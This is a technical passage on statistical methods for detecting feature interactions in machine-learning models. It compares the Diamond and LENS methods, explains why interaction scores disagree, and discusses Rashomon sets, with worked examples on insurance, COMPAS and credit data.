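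The first data set covered 442 people with diabetes and ten measurements of each, including age, blood pressure and blood tests. Diamond selected an interaction between body mass index and triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, in predicting how the disease progresses over a year with three of six kinds of model. With the transformer, it instead selected blood pressure with high-density lipoproteins and age with sex. Chen and colleagues support the first finding with studies that link high body mass index and high triglycerides to diabetes, but those links would also appear if the two had separate effects. Of the three studies they cite, one is about osteoporosis in people who already have diabetes, and another is about weight loss after stomach surgery.

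The fruit fly data are the same 7,809 DNA sequences that Basu and colleagues used for iterative random forests. With the standard network, three of Diamond's top five pairs were known physical interactions. The count was also three with boosted trees, four with factorisation machines and five with the transformer. The top five from each of the two permutation methods included none. This comparison is more convincing than the diabetes result, although a physical interaction doesn't imply a non-additive effect.

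The explanations for the remaining pairs are weaker. Diamond selected an interaction between the proteins Twist and Zeste, for which Chen and colleagues found no direct evidence. They call it a transitive interaction because both proteins interact with a third, and they list six candidates for the third protein. Most pairs of well-studied proteins may share such a partner, and Chen and colleagues don't report how many randomly chosen pairs do. They acknowledge that Diamond can't separate direct from transitive interactions.

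The largest data set followed 14,407 Americans, of whom 4,785 had died by 1992. Earlier research supported three of the top ten pairs. One paired sex with the sedimentation rate, a blood test for inflammation. High values predict death, and an earlier study had found that sex weakens this association, which is evidence that the two interact rather than just being separate risk factors.

### How LENS compares two models

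LENS asks whether the same learning algorithm would learn an interaction again from different data. It divides the rows into three equal parts, for discovery, confirmation and evaluation:

1. Train one model on the discovery rows and another on the confirmation rows, with the same algorithm.
2. For every pair of features, compute the first model's joint-effect surface and subtract both main effects. Rank the pairs by the energy of what remains.
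3. Compute the same tables for the second model, taking the values of the other features from the evaluation rows.
4. Measure how much of the first model's table the second model reproduces.
5. Keep the pairs whose reproduced strength is significantly above a minimum.

Let r be a pair's table from the first model and r′ its table from the second. The replication ratio is

θ = mean(r × r′) / mean(r²)

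where the means run over the cells. It is 1 if the second model reproduces the pattern exactly and 0 if it reproduces none of it. It can also exceed 1, if the second model has a stronger version of the pattern, or be negative, if the pattern is reversed.

The next table uses the interaction from the small example with one changed cell, and two invented results for the second model.

| | First model: x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 | Second model, result A: x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 | Second model, result B: x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
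|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 6.7 | −6.7 | 5 | −5 | 8 | −8 |
| x₁ = 2 | 6.7 | −6.7 | 3 | −3 | −8 | 8 |
| x₁ = 3 | −13.3 | 13.3 | −8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

In result A, the products of matching cells average 53, and the energy of the first table is 89, so θ is 0.6. In result B, the products in the first two rows cancel, so θ is 0. The interaction in B is slightly stronger than in A (6.5 compared with 5.7), so a rule that only required a strong interaction in both models would accept B. LENS rejects it because the second model has learned a different pattern.

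The comparison removes noise because the two models share no training rows. Their accidental patterns are therefore independent, so the products of those patterns average to zero over repeated samples. The energy from a single model can't average to zero because squares are never negative.

### Why agreement isn't enough

The replication ratio does not depend on the size of the interaction. If every number in both tables were a thousand times smaller, θ would still be 0.6. This is a problem because an algorithm can produce the same false interaction on every sample, as the three-leaf tree does when it can split only one branch. Gao and Sun prove that a rule based on the ratio alone will eventually keep any pattern that both models converge to, however weak it is.

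LENS therefore also requires a minimum reproduced strength. Let a be the strength of the pair in the first model (the square root of its energy), s the typical strength over all pairs (their root mean square), and σ the standard deviation of the first model's predictions. The reproduced strength is θa, and a pair passes only if this is significantly above

max(0.25a, 0.25s, 0.02σ)

| Term | The pair must reproduce more than | What it rules out |
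|---|---|---|
| 0.25a | A quarter of its own strength | Strong pairs that barely replicate |
| 0.25s | A quarter of the typical strength | Pairs that replicate but are weak compared with the others |
| 0.02σ | 2% of the spread of the predictions | Faint patterns in a model that has learned no real interactions |

In the example, a is 9.4. If s is 3 and σ is 20, the three terms are 2.4, 0.75 and 0.4, so the pair has to reproduce more than 2.4. Result A reproduces 5.7, so it passes.

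The last term is necessary because the other two shrink along with the interactions. Without it, the neural network returned an average of 16, 146 and 403 false pairs on data that had only main effects, with 10, 30 and 50 features respectively. Its smooth tables had the same faint errors on both samples. On F₁ to F₁₀, only 2% of the pairs it returned without this term were false, because the real interactions there raise the typical strength s.

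The second model matters just as much. On a design with 50 features and three true interactions, LENS with boosted trees returned 3.0 pairs on average. When Gao and Sun kept every pair that exceeded the last two terms in the first model, the average was 6.1 pairs, half of them false. Requiring the pair to exceed the same minimum in the second model lowered the average only to 5.9. Models trained on different noise often gave a false interaction similar strength but a different pattern.

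### What the LENS guarantee covers

Each evaluation row gives a separate estimate of θ. LENS uses the mean and standard error of these estimates to calculate a p-value for each pair, then applies one Benjamini–Yekutieli correction over all pairs. Because the p-values come from evaluation rows, they can be extremely small without further training. Testing 1,225 pairs took about four minutes on one graphics processor, most of it spent computing 1.7 billion predictions.

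Gao and Sun prove that the false discovery rate is at most 5% as the number of evaluation rows grows, where a false discovery is a pair that this second model reproduces too weakly. The proof treats both models as fixed, so it accounts for the uncertainty from sampling the evaluation rows but not for how the results would differ with a third model.

With thousands of evaluation rows, that sampling uncertainty is tiny. Changing the significance level from 1% to 20% didn't alter any list on the artificial data, and dropping the significance test changed very little. The minimum strength largely determines which pairs LENS reports.

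### Tests of both methods on independent features

Gao and Sun compared LENS with Diamond, using Diamond's official code. Their figures for Diamond on F₁ to F₁₀ agree with its developers' claim that it meets its target there. Independent replication would still be valuable, because Gao and Sun's preprint proposes LENS.

The next table adds results for 10 and 30 features to the earlier results for 50. The data have no correlation and only main effects, so every reported pair is false. The false discovery rate therefore equals the share of runs that return any pair.

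| Method and model | 10 features | 30 features | 50 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LENS, boosted trees | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| LENS, network | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Diamond, boosted trees | 40% | 85% | 90% |
| Diamond, network | 30% | 15% | 65% |

Most of Diamond's rates are far above its 20% target, although its lists were short, averaging at most 2.6 pairs. Poor knockoffs are probably not the cause, because knockoffs are easiest to build for independent normal features. In 96% of the false pairs from boosted trees, both features had main effects. The model had represented a little of their curved effects as an interaction, and knockoffs carry no signal that could produce a similar error. Diamond's counting rule leaves out these false pairs. Lowering the target to 5% didn't change any figure in the table, as expected if the false pairs rank above nearly all the knockoff pairs.

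Diamond did much better when there were interactions to find. With three true interactions among 50 features, it found 93% of the true pairs and kept the share of false interactions within its target with both models. LENS returned exactly the three true pairs in 19 of 20 runs with boosted trees and in all 20 with the network.

The next table shows the results for F₁ to F₁₀ with 30 features. A pair is material if its interaction strength is at least 2% of the function's standard deviation.

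| Method and model | Share of reported pairs that are false | Labelled pairs found | Material pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| LENS, boosted trees | 0% | 62% | 91% |
| LENS, network | 0% | 66% | 100% |
| Diamond, boosted trees | 7% | 31% | 45% |
| Diamond, network | 10% | 29% | 47% |

The last two columns differ because 40 of the 104 labelled pairs fall below 2%. Of these, 38 come from splitting a higher-order term into pairs. For example, F₇ contains 1/(1 + (x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈)²), so all ten pairs of those features are labelled as interactions. With inputs between 0 and 1, the squared product averages 0.004, so the term is almost constant, while another part of F₇ has a standard deviation of 0.9. LENS returned three of the 14 labelled pairs in F₇. The other two of the 40 pairs are the ones without any interaction, which come from expressions such as |x₆ + x₇| in F₅.

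The definition of a material pair favours LENS, which uses the same 2% minimum. But with the threshold lowered to 1%, LENS still found 76% to 81% of the material pairs, while Diamond found 38%. LENS also found about twice as many of all the labelled pairs, and Diamond missed a third of even the strongest pairs. These results fit Chen and colleagues' own observation that Diamond tends to overestimate its false discovery rate, which makes its cutoff too strict.

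### Choosing the minimum strength

Gao and Sun recalculated their results with other values of the last term. The false-pair figures combine results from the design above and from one that includes correlated copies.

| Minimum, as a share of the spread of predictions | Runs with a false pair: trees | Runs with a false pair: network | Material pairs found: trees | Material pairs found: network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
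| 0% | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 33% | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 6% | 7% | 91% | 100% |
| 3% | 0% | 2% | 82% | 88% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 64% | 70% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 16% | 22% |

They chose the 2% minimum in pilot runs because it was the smallest value they tried that kept false pairs rare on data without interactions and nearly always recovered the three true pairs in the other design. The pilot runs used different random samples but the same designs, so the low rates of false pairs in those designs partly reflect tuning. Noisier data or a different learning algorithm could need a higher minimum.

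Adding a strong main effect to a model also raises the minimum strength for every pair, even pairs that don't include the feature with that effect, because it widens the spread of the model's predictions. Rare interactions are especially likely to fall below the minimum. The earlier 20-point penalty for one applicant in 400 has a strength of about 1 point, so LENS would ignore it in a model whose predictions have a standard deviation above 50 points.

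Gao and Sun suggest replacing the 2% with the smallest effect that matters in the application. For example, an insurer could set the minimum at 0.01 on the logarithm of the claim rate, or a change of about 1% in the rate. This is better than the default whenever someone can name such an effect, but accidental patterns may still exceed the minimum.

### Different questions and different data

The comparison needs care because the two methods test different hypotheses. Diamond sets no minimum strength, so a real interaction with a strength of 1% is a correct finding for Diamond but a false one for LENS. Gao and Sun score both methods against the formula that produced the data, which is closer to Diamond's hypothesis than to that of their own method, LENS.

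Using a second model also leaves LENS with less training data for each model. Each trains on only a third of the rows, or about 6,700 of the 20,000 in these tests, so LENS can confirm only interactions that are detectable with that many rows. This mainly makes weak pairs harder to detect. The evaluation part could be much smaller, leaving more rows for training, because its sampling error rarely affects the result. Rotating the three parts would use the data more fully, but Gao and Sun have no proof that the guarantee would still hold.

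Diamond is therefore more attractive when there are few rows and the feature distribution is well understood, as in some genetic studies, provided there is good reason to expect at least a few interactions. LENS is the better choice when there are many rows, especially if the data may contain no interactions.

Neither method, as published, tests a model that is already in use. Diamond's model includes knockoffs among its inputs, and LENS trains two new models. An auditor who has the learning algorithm and enough fresh data could use the deployed model as the first LENS model and train only the second.

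## Why detectors disagree about the same model

Two detectors can give opposite answers about the same model even if both work as intended. They may average at different stages, divide by different quantities, or start from different inputs. A five-feature function is enough to show most of these differences.

### One function and seven scores

Let each feature be −1 or 1, independently and equally often, and let the model be

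f = 10x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄x₅

By the general definition, x₁ interacts with x₂, and x₃ interacts with x₄ as part of a three-way interaction. Each of the two products adds or subtracts 1, so they affect the predictions equally, but the scores don't reflect this. The units differ between rows, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable.

| Detector | x₁ and x₂ | x₃ and x₄ |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise H² | 0.0099 | Undefined |
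| Interaction energy | 1 | 0 |
| Greenwell's score | 1 | 0 |
| FAST, applied to the predictions (error reduction per row) | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction value (average size, both halves added) | 1 | 0.5 |
| ArchDetect | 1 | 1 |
| iLOCO with ideal models | 1 | 1 |

For x₁ and x₂, H² is 1/101, as in the earlier four-feature example. For x₃ and x₄, averaging over x₅ leaves a flat surface, so the energy is 0 and H² is 0/0.

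With an input of all 1s and a baseline of all −1s, the four-prediction difference for x₃ and x₄ is 4 when x₅ is 1 and −4 when x₅ is −1. ArchDetect squares these differences before averaging them, so they don't cancel.

The score that Greenwell and colleagues propose depends on how much the standard deviation of one feature's curve changes with the value of the other feature. When x₂ is 1, the curve for x₁ runs from −11 to 11, with a standard deviation of 15.6. When x₂ is −1, it runs from −9 to 9, with a standard deviation of 12.7. The standard deviation of 15.6 and 12.7 is 2. The curve for x₂ has the same standard deviation at both values of x₁, which gives 0. The score is the average of 2 and 0, which is 1.

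Even this number depends on convention. The formula divides by one less than the number of values, and dividing by the number of values instead would give 0.5. For categorical features, it uses a quarter of each curve's range rather than its standard deviation, so declaring the same two columns categorical would change the score to 0.35.

In practice, H² for x₃ and x₄ is rarely undefined. In a sample of 500 rows, the mean of x₅ is typically about 0.045 away from zero, so the surface is roughly ±0.045x₃x₄. On a grid with equal weights, H² is then exactly 1, about a hundred times its value for x₁ and x₂. x₃ and x₄ do interact, but the high score is right only by luck, because two irrelevant features with an equally faint surface of the same shape would also score 1.

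### Sources of disagreement

Detectors can disagree because they differ in what they average and when. The energy, H², Greenwell's score and FAST all average over the other features before measuring the interaction, so effects of opposite sign cancel. ArchDetect measures the interaction in each context before averaging. The result also depends on which rows are used. If x₅ were 1 in 75% of the rows, its mean would be 0.5 and the energy for x₃ and x₄ would be 0.25, although the model is the same.

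**Normalisation.** Deleting 10x₁ from the model leaves the interaction between x₁ and x₂ unchanged, with its energy still at 1. However, H² rises from 0.01 to 1, while Greenwell's score falls from 1 to 0. Analysts using the two scores would therefore draw opposite conclusions about how the interaction had changed.

**Output scale.** Suppose f gives log-odds and one program converts them to probabilities. The term 10x₁ puts nearly every probability close to 0 or 1, and the strength of the interaction between x₁ and x₂ falls from 1 to 0.00008. The conversion also makes x₂ and x₃ interact, although they don't interact in log-odds.

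**Baseline.** If the baseline and the input have the same value of x₄, replacing x₄ changes nothing, so the four-prediction test for x₃ and x₄ gives a difference of 0. In the example, this would happen half the time with real rows as baselines. Averaging over many baselines avoids relying on a single choice.

**Credit for higher-order terms.** Indices differ in how much of the product x₃x₄x₅ they credit to the pair x₃ and x₄, and no single share is correct. The Shapley interaction value gives the pair half of the product. The Shapley–Taylor index, when limited to pairs, gives each of the three pairs a third so that the shares add up to the whole. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) describes several such indices, which distribute a prediction over interactions up to an order that the user chooses. It also cites a result by Bordt and von Luxburg that indices of order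 n recover additive models with interactions up to that order. At order three, the whole product therefore goes to the set of three features and none goes to the pair. Two people using the same index could disagree about the pair because they chose different maximum orders.

**Structure or behaviour.** All the scores in the table depend only on predictions, so two models with identical predictions get identical scores. NID scores can differ between such models because NID uses a network's weights. Suppose we add two hidden units to a network, each computing max(x₁ + x₃, 0), with output weights of 1 and −1. The units cancel, so no prediction changes, but the NID score for x₁ and x₃ rises by 2. Similarly, a count of shared paths can differ between two tree ensembles that compute the same function.

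### How the rankings compare on known functions

These differences matter less when a model contains few interactions that cancel. Gao and Sun compared H² with the energy on twelve functions (F₁ to F₁₀, Friedman's benchmark and another smooth function) and also tested other detectors. The next table contains only scores computed on the same fitted models. TreeSHAP computes Shapley interaction values for trees, and Integrated Hessians uses second derivatives of a smooth network.

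| Model | Score | Recall@15 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Interaction energy | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| XGBoost | TreeSHAP | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| XGBoost | H² | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Neural network | Interaction energy | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Neural network | Integrated Hessians | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | NID | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Within each model, the energy performs about as well as the best model-specific score. It needs only predictions, so an auditor without access to a model's internals loses little accuracy by using it on functions like these. The energy did better on the network than on the trees, so some of the errors in the tree rankings come from what the trees learned rather than from the detector.

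The close agreement between the energy and TreeSHAP probably depends on the choice of functions. The inputs of F₁ to F₁₀ lie between 0 and 1, so a product such as x₃x₄x₅ doesn't average to zero when one feature varies. With inputs centred on zero, as in the worked example, the energy could miss pairs that TreeSHAP finds.

NID's result is not comparable to the average AUC of 0.92 in its original tests, although it looks much worse. With 10 true pairs and 425 false ones, an AUC of 0.92 means that a true pair has, on average, 34 false pairs ranked above it, more than enough to fill the top 15. Those tests also used networks trained with an L1 penalty to aid detection.

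Gao and Sun also ran reference implementations, which are the programs that other researchers have published for their own methods.

| Program | Basis of the score | Recall@15 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP-IQ | Shapley interactions for tree ensembles | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Archipelago | Four-prediction tests in two contexts | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| SHAP-IQ | Approximate Shapley interactions for any model | 0.72 | 0.71 |
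| Faith-Shap | Another Shapley interaction index | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| *hstats* | H-statistic | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| iRF | Features that share tree paths | 0.44 | 0.22 |

This second table doesn't compare the programs under the same conditions, so a difference between two of them can come from the model, the settings or the amount of sampling as well as from the definition of the score. TreeSHAP-IQ, SHAP-IQ and Faith-Shap use closely related Shapley indices, but their recall ranges from 0.56 to 0.87. These figures alone are not enough to conclude that the Faith-Shap index is a poor measure of interaction.

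Archipelago and iRF have much lower average precision than recall, so false pairs rank above many of the true ones. For example, three true pairs at ranks 5, 10 and 15 give a Recall@15 of 1, the same as if they held the top three ranks. But the precision at each of those ranks is only 20%, so average precision is 0.2 instead of 1. Average precision is the better guide for someone who will examine only a few pairs.

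### Where other comparisons agree and conflict

ArchDetect did far better than the Shapley indices in tests by Tsang and colleagues, but TreeSHAP did better than Archipelago in Gao and Sun's tests. The results conflict mostly because the test functions differ, so a detector's rank in one of these tests is weak evidence of its rank in the other. Tsang and colleagues chose logical rules that suit ArchDetect's two contexts, while Gao and Sun used sums of smaller terms whose interactions extend over much of the input space.

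Correlation between features can also make two detectors rank the same interactions in opposite orders. In one setting of the REPID experiments by Herbinger and colleagues, x₁ and x₃ interact equally with x₂, but x₁ and x₂ are correlated. H ranked x₃ higher, while a global Shapley index ranked x₁ higher. They computed this index by summing the absolute Shapley interaction values over 100 rows and dividing by the total for all partners of the chosen feature.

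Herbinger and colleagues explain that the positive correlation increases the denominator of H, while the Shapley index combines the interaction with the covariance of the two features. Changing the main effects made H misleading but did not change the Shapley index's ranking.

All these experiments come from people who were proposing one of the detectors. Reviews offer another perspective, but they don't independently test the rankings. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) calls H "a versatile and robust tool" and says that because H has no units, it is easier to compare features and even models. Gao and Sun's results contradict that advice for ranking pairs. But the 2024 paper agrees with other work that H's estimates are unstable when computed from samples of rows, that its values can exceed 1, and that it has no agreed cutoff.

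Results on French motor insurance data are harder to interpret. Gao and Sun report that five of the 36 pairs of rating factors have a nonzero H in a boosted model that Havrylenko and Heger published in 2024. An earlier study by Schelldorfer and Wüthrich also identified five pairs, but only two pairs appear in both lists. Gao and Sun's method, LENS, kept 11 pairs in at least four of five random splits of the data, including all eight pairs from the two studies. The studies used different models as well as different detectors, so we can't tell from their disagreement which detector is better.

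Within Gao and Sun's analysis, ranking feature pairs by energy and testing whether they replicated also gave different lists. Vehicle age and region ranked about fifth by energy, but LENS never kept the pair because a second model reproduced at most 21% of its pattern. Vehicle brand and fuel type ranked about 20th, yet LENS kept the pair in every split.

To compare the two lists, Gao and Sun added the same number of pairs from each to an additive model and measured the error on held-out policies. With about 184,000 policies per model, the highest-energy pairs gave 79% of the improvement that the LENS pairs gave, and with 20,000 policies they gave 64%. This favours LENS for choosing terms to add to a tariff, but it doesn't show that the energy ranking is wrong about the first model.

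### Resolving a disagreement

It is best to start with the cheapest explanation and retrain the model only if nothing else settles the question.

1. **Match the scale and the data.** Run both detectors on the same fitted model, with the same rows and output scale. Check whether each score is squared, what it is divided by, and whether the software treats the features as numbers or categories. A single joint-effect surface per pair is enough to compute the energy, H² and Greenwell's score, so any remaining difference between those three must come from their formulas.

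2. **Inspect the residual table.** Subtract both main effects from the surface and look at the size and location of what remains. For x₁ and x₂ in the worked example, the four residuals are 1, −1, −1 and 1, compared with main effects of 10 and −10. The interaction is a small part of the surface, as H² indicates, but still moves each prediction by a full unit. The table can also reveal noise. In one of Gao and Sun's insurance models, 62% of the energy for vehicle age and region came from new cars, with a separate correction for each region based on a few hundred to a few thousand cars. A second model made corrections of similar size, but they did not match.

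3. **Check the ICE curves for cancellation.** In the example, half the curves for x₃ rise and half fall. Recomputing the surface for x₃ and x₄ on rows where x₅ is 1 raises the energy from 0 to 1, which identifies x₅ as the third feature. A model with 50 features would have 48 candidates, so it helps to know beforehand whether cancellation is likely. One way is to compare the energy with the average squared four-prediction difference over random pairs of rows, which is four times the energy if independent features interact in the same way in every context. Here the average is 4 for both pairs, but the energy is 1 for x₁ and x₂ and 0 for x₃ and x₄, so the second interaction must vary between contexts.

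4. **Plant a known interaction.** Add a product of two features to the model's output, then see which detectors find it. This takes no training, because a short program can call the model and add the extra term to each prediction. Subtracting each feature's mean before multiplying avoids adding main effects if the features are independent. The product's coefficient can then be set to give the planted interaction the same strength as the disputed one.

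Where one adds the interaction matters as much as its strength. The next table shows the results of adding three different terms, one at a time, to the worked example.

| Planted term | Pair tested | Energy | H² | Greenwell's score | ArchDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₃ | x₁ and x₃ | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂x₃ | x₂ and x₃ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂x₃x₄ | x₂ and x₃ | 0 | Undefined | 0 | 1 |

H² barely detects the first term because x₁ has a large main effect. Greenwell's score misses the second because neither feature has a main effect. The energy detects both but misses the third, whose effect averages to zero. A useful test therefore adds known interaction terms to features whose main effects are similar to those of the disputed pair, and includes at least one term whose sign depends on a third feature. Repeating the test with smaller coefficients shows how weak an interaction each detector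 can find.

Detectors that use weights or tree paths can't find an interaction term added only to the model's output. Testing these detectors requires adding the term to the training outcomes and retraining the model. If the detector still misses the term, the energy of the planted pair in the new model helps show whether the model learned the interaction.

Planting a known interaction tests whether a detector misses real interactions, but not how often it reports false ones. If only one detector reports a pair and the ICE curves show no cancellation, refitting the model to simulated additive data is the more relevant check.

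## Why equally accurate models contain different interactions

Two models can contain different interactions and still predict equally well. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. A Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within a chosen margin, ε, of a reference model's loss. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that some additive models in such a set rely heavily on interaction terms, while others may do as well with main effects alone.

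### Why accuracy doesn't settle the question

Weak interactions have little effect on accuracy. Suppose the outcome is 0.1x₁x₂ plus noise with variance 1, and each feature is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability. A model with coefficient c instead of 0.1 adds (c − 0.1)² to the expected squared error. If we accept any model within 1% of the lowest possible error, c can be anywhere from 0, which means no interaction, to 0.2, which is twice the true value. Even a 0.1% margin allows values from about 0.07 to 0.13, because c can differ from 0.1 by the square root of the allowed increase in error.

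Correlated features can also replace one another. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026), which searches for near-optimal models with few features, describes a case where feature 599 replaces feature 600 and has a similar importance. If either feature interacted with a third, this substitution would also change which features make up the interacting pair. The same kind of substitution within a single model produces proxy pairs.

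Finally, learning algorithms make different systematic errors. In tests on known functions, *How do features act in an individual prediction?* found that random forests added small false interactions between features whose true effects were additive. The proxy pairs that Gao and Sun found are another example, since they appeared in boosted trees but rarely in a neural network.

### Interaction scores across a Rashomon set

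Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set*, measure how much a pair's score can vary among near-optimal models. Their score uses the loss. Let φ₁ be the rise in loss when random values replace x₁, φ₂ the same for x₂, and φ₁₂ the rise when random values replace both. The score is

FIS₁₂ = φ₁₂ − φ₁ − φ₂

This score resembles the iLOCO score with the sign reversed, but it is computed by shuffling features in a fixed model instead of retraining without them. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is equally likely to be −1 or 1. With squared error, a perfect model of x₁x₂ then scores 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, and a perfect model of x₁ + x₂ scores 0.

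But the additive model's score of zero depends on the correlation between the features and on the loss. If the two features have a correlation of 0.9, the additive model scores 1.8. Li and colleagues write their loss for pairs as an average absolute error. With that loss, the additive model scores −0.5 even when the features are independent, which is half the score of the pure product.

To sample the Rashomon set, they start from one trained model and multiply its inputs by adjustable factors:

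1. Set every factor to 1, which leaves the model unchanged.
2. Raise the factor for one feature in steps until the loss exceeds the margin, then continue with smaller steps. Do the same downwards.
3. Repeat for every feature, keeping the models within the margin.
4. Combine the factors of two features and compute the pair's score in each combined model.

This avoids retraining, but it explores only stretched and compressed versions of one model. If two features have additive effects in the original model, they also do in every version of it, so the search can't find a near-optimal model with an interaction that the original lacks.

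The combined models can also exceed the margin. Take the model x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with the same independent features. Multiplying either feature by 1.1 adds 0.02 to the squared error, so two separate changes would add 0.04. Multiplying both by 1.1 adds 0.064, while multiplying one by 1.1 and the other by 0.9 adds 0.020. Li and colleagues show this difference in a Halo plot, which has a circle for a fixed sum of separate changes and a second curve for the joint change. Their swarm plot has one row per pair and one dot per model, with the score shown by the dot's position and the loss by its colour.

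### Results on formulas and the COMPAS data

The score also had an AUC of 1.0 on the four functions that Tsang and colleagues used to test ArchDetect. However, Li and colleagues computed the score in the same contexts as ArchDetect, and they show that it then reduces to the same four-prediction difference if the model's errors all have the same sign. This result therefore repeats ArchDetect's and doesn't test the Rashomon set.

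A more relevant experiment started from a network trained on one of these functions. The network's interactions matched those in the formula little better than chance (an AUC of 0.56). In the set of models built around this network, the range of every pair's score passed the detection threshold. Li and colleagues conclude that other models in the set can make up for interactions that one model doesn't preserve. But one of the four pairs they plot doesn't interact in the formula, so a range that passes the threshold isn't evidence of a true interaction.

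They then used records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict reoffending from six features. They compared three ways of collecting near-optimal networks: retraining from new random starting weights, disturbing the trained weights, and their own search. The table gives the lowest and highest scores in thousandths.

| Pair | New starting weights | Disturbed weights | Rescaled inputs |
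|---|---|---|---|
| Age and race | −0.008 to 0.006 | −0.26 to 0.11 | −0.89 to 2.07 |
| Prior offences and juvenile crime | −0.021 to 0.019 | −0.19 to 0.22 | −6.80 to 2.59 |
| Prior offences and current charge | −0.022 to 0.022 | −0.29 to 0.22 | −4.23 to 2.22 |
| Gender and current charge | −0.020 to 0.016 | −0.35 to 0.21 | −13.62 to 3.71 |

Every method's range includes zero for all 15 pairs. The ranges from rescaling are between 77 and 479 times as wide as those from new starting weights. Li and colleagues count the wider ranges as better coverage of the set of near-optimal models, which is fair if the question is what those models could contain. The narrow ranges are more useful for predicting what the model from the next training run will probably contain.

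The margin is also wide compared with the scores. It was an absolute loss of 0.05, more than three times the largest interaction score in the table (0.014), so models with and without the interaction can easily fall within it. The retrained networks' scores are so close to zero that these networks may have contained almost no interactions that could differ between them.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "empirical Rashomon set" for only those near-optimal models that the chosen training procedures can reach. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024) extends the comparison of pair scores across sampling methods and margins to other data, including the FICO credit data. *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, by Li, Barnard and Deng, argues that a sampler should work with any reference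 model and loss function, and should return a small set of valid models with diverse attributions. A set chosen for diversity is good for finding extremes, but the share of its models that contain an interaction doesn't estimate how common the interaction is among near-optimal models.

Other recent work compares single features, but some of its lessons also apply to pairs. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), models whose accuracies differed by less than four percentage points had highly correlated rankings of all 47 features (0.83 to 0.98), mainly because the same features barely mattered in each model. Their top-five lists had an average Jaccard similarity (the number of items in both lists divided by the number in either) of only 0.44. Rankings of 1,225 pairs, most of them negligible, could likewise be highly correlated even if the models'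 strongest pairs differed. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports disagreement between accurate models of different classes across 24 data sets, and trying six kinds of linear model didn't remove the disagreement between linear models and trees.

### French motor insurance

Gao and Sun give the most detailed example from real data for pairs of features. Their data cover 678,013 French motor policies with nine rating factors, which form 36 pairs. The two earlier studies of these data agree on only two pairs, vehicle age with fuel type and driver age with bonus-malus level (a rating that depends on a driver's claims history). Vehicle age with brand was the strongest pair in all of Gao and Sun's discovery models, but it isn't among the five pairs in Havrylenko and Heger's boosted model.

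For each of five random splits, Gao and Sun trained two boosted models on separate sets of policies and applied LENS. In the first split, the second model reproduced 78% of the pattern for vehicle age and brand but only 3% of the pattern for vehicle age and region. The next table shows how the results varied.

| Pair | Average rank by energy | Splits that kept it | Share reproduced, lowest to highest |
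|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle age and brand | 1.0 | 5 | 78% to 106% |
| Driver age and bonus-malus | 2.2 | 5 | 43% to 89% |
| Vehicle age and fuel type | 11.4 | 5 | 47% to 145% |
| Vehicle age and bonus-malus | 5.2 | 4 | 23% to 119% |
| Brand and bonus-malus | 8.6 | 4 | 8% to 100% |
| Region and bonus-malus | 5.4 | 1 | 0% to 44% |
| Vehicle age and region | 4.6 | 0 | 3% to 21% |

The second model reproduced the pattern for brand and bonus-malus completely or hardly at all, depending on how the policies were randomly split, which is a good reason not to rely on one split. The interaction between driver age and bonus-malus is better supported, and its shape was the same in both models of the first split. A bonus-malus level of 95 raised the predicted claim rate more for drivers under 36, and less for drivers over 43, than it would if the two features had separate effects. However, the five splits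 reuse the same policies, so reproducing the interaction in all five is weaker evidence than reproducing it in five independent data sets.

Gao and Sun next added the selected pairs to an additive model and measured its Poisson deviance, an error measure for counts, on policies not used to train either model. The table shows the reduction in deviance relative to the additive model alone, in thousandths.

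| Policies per model | Pairs kept, average | Gain from kept pairs | Gain from all 36 pairs | Gain from the full boosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 6.6 | 2.69 | 1.55 | −1.60 |
| 50,000 | 9.0 | 2.79 | 2.58 | 4.45 |
| 184,000 | 12.0 | 3.35 | 3.73 | 7.49 |

With the full data, the 12 kept pairs gave 90% of the gain from all 36. But those 12 gave only 45% of the boosted model's gain, and all 36 gave half. The shortfall could come from interactions among three or more features, or from the simple way Gao and Sun added each pair, as a fixed table from the first model multiplied by one coefficient.

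The first row is the most informative about replication. With 20,000 policies, the boosted model predicted worse than the additive model, but adding a few of the interactions it had learned still improved the additive model's predictions. Adding all 36 pairs brought in more noise and gave a smaller gain. The list grew mostly by gaining new pairs, since 73% of the pairs kept with 20,000 policies remained with the full data.

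### Two credit data sets

The credit results are much less stable. HELOC contains 10,459 credit applications, and the UCI data contain 30,000 cardholders. Each dataset has 23 features, so 253 feature pairs. Gao and Sun found that the boosted model predicted no better than an additive one on either dataset.

| | HELOC | UCI credit |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs kept, average | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Jaccard similarity between splits | 0.05 | 0.21 |
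| Log loss, additive model | 0.5508 | 0.4312 |
| Log loss with kept pairs | 0.5508 | 0.4303 |
| Log loss with all 253 pairs | 0.5915 | 0.4421 |

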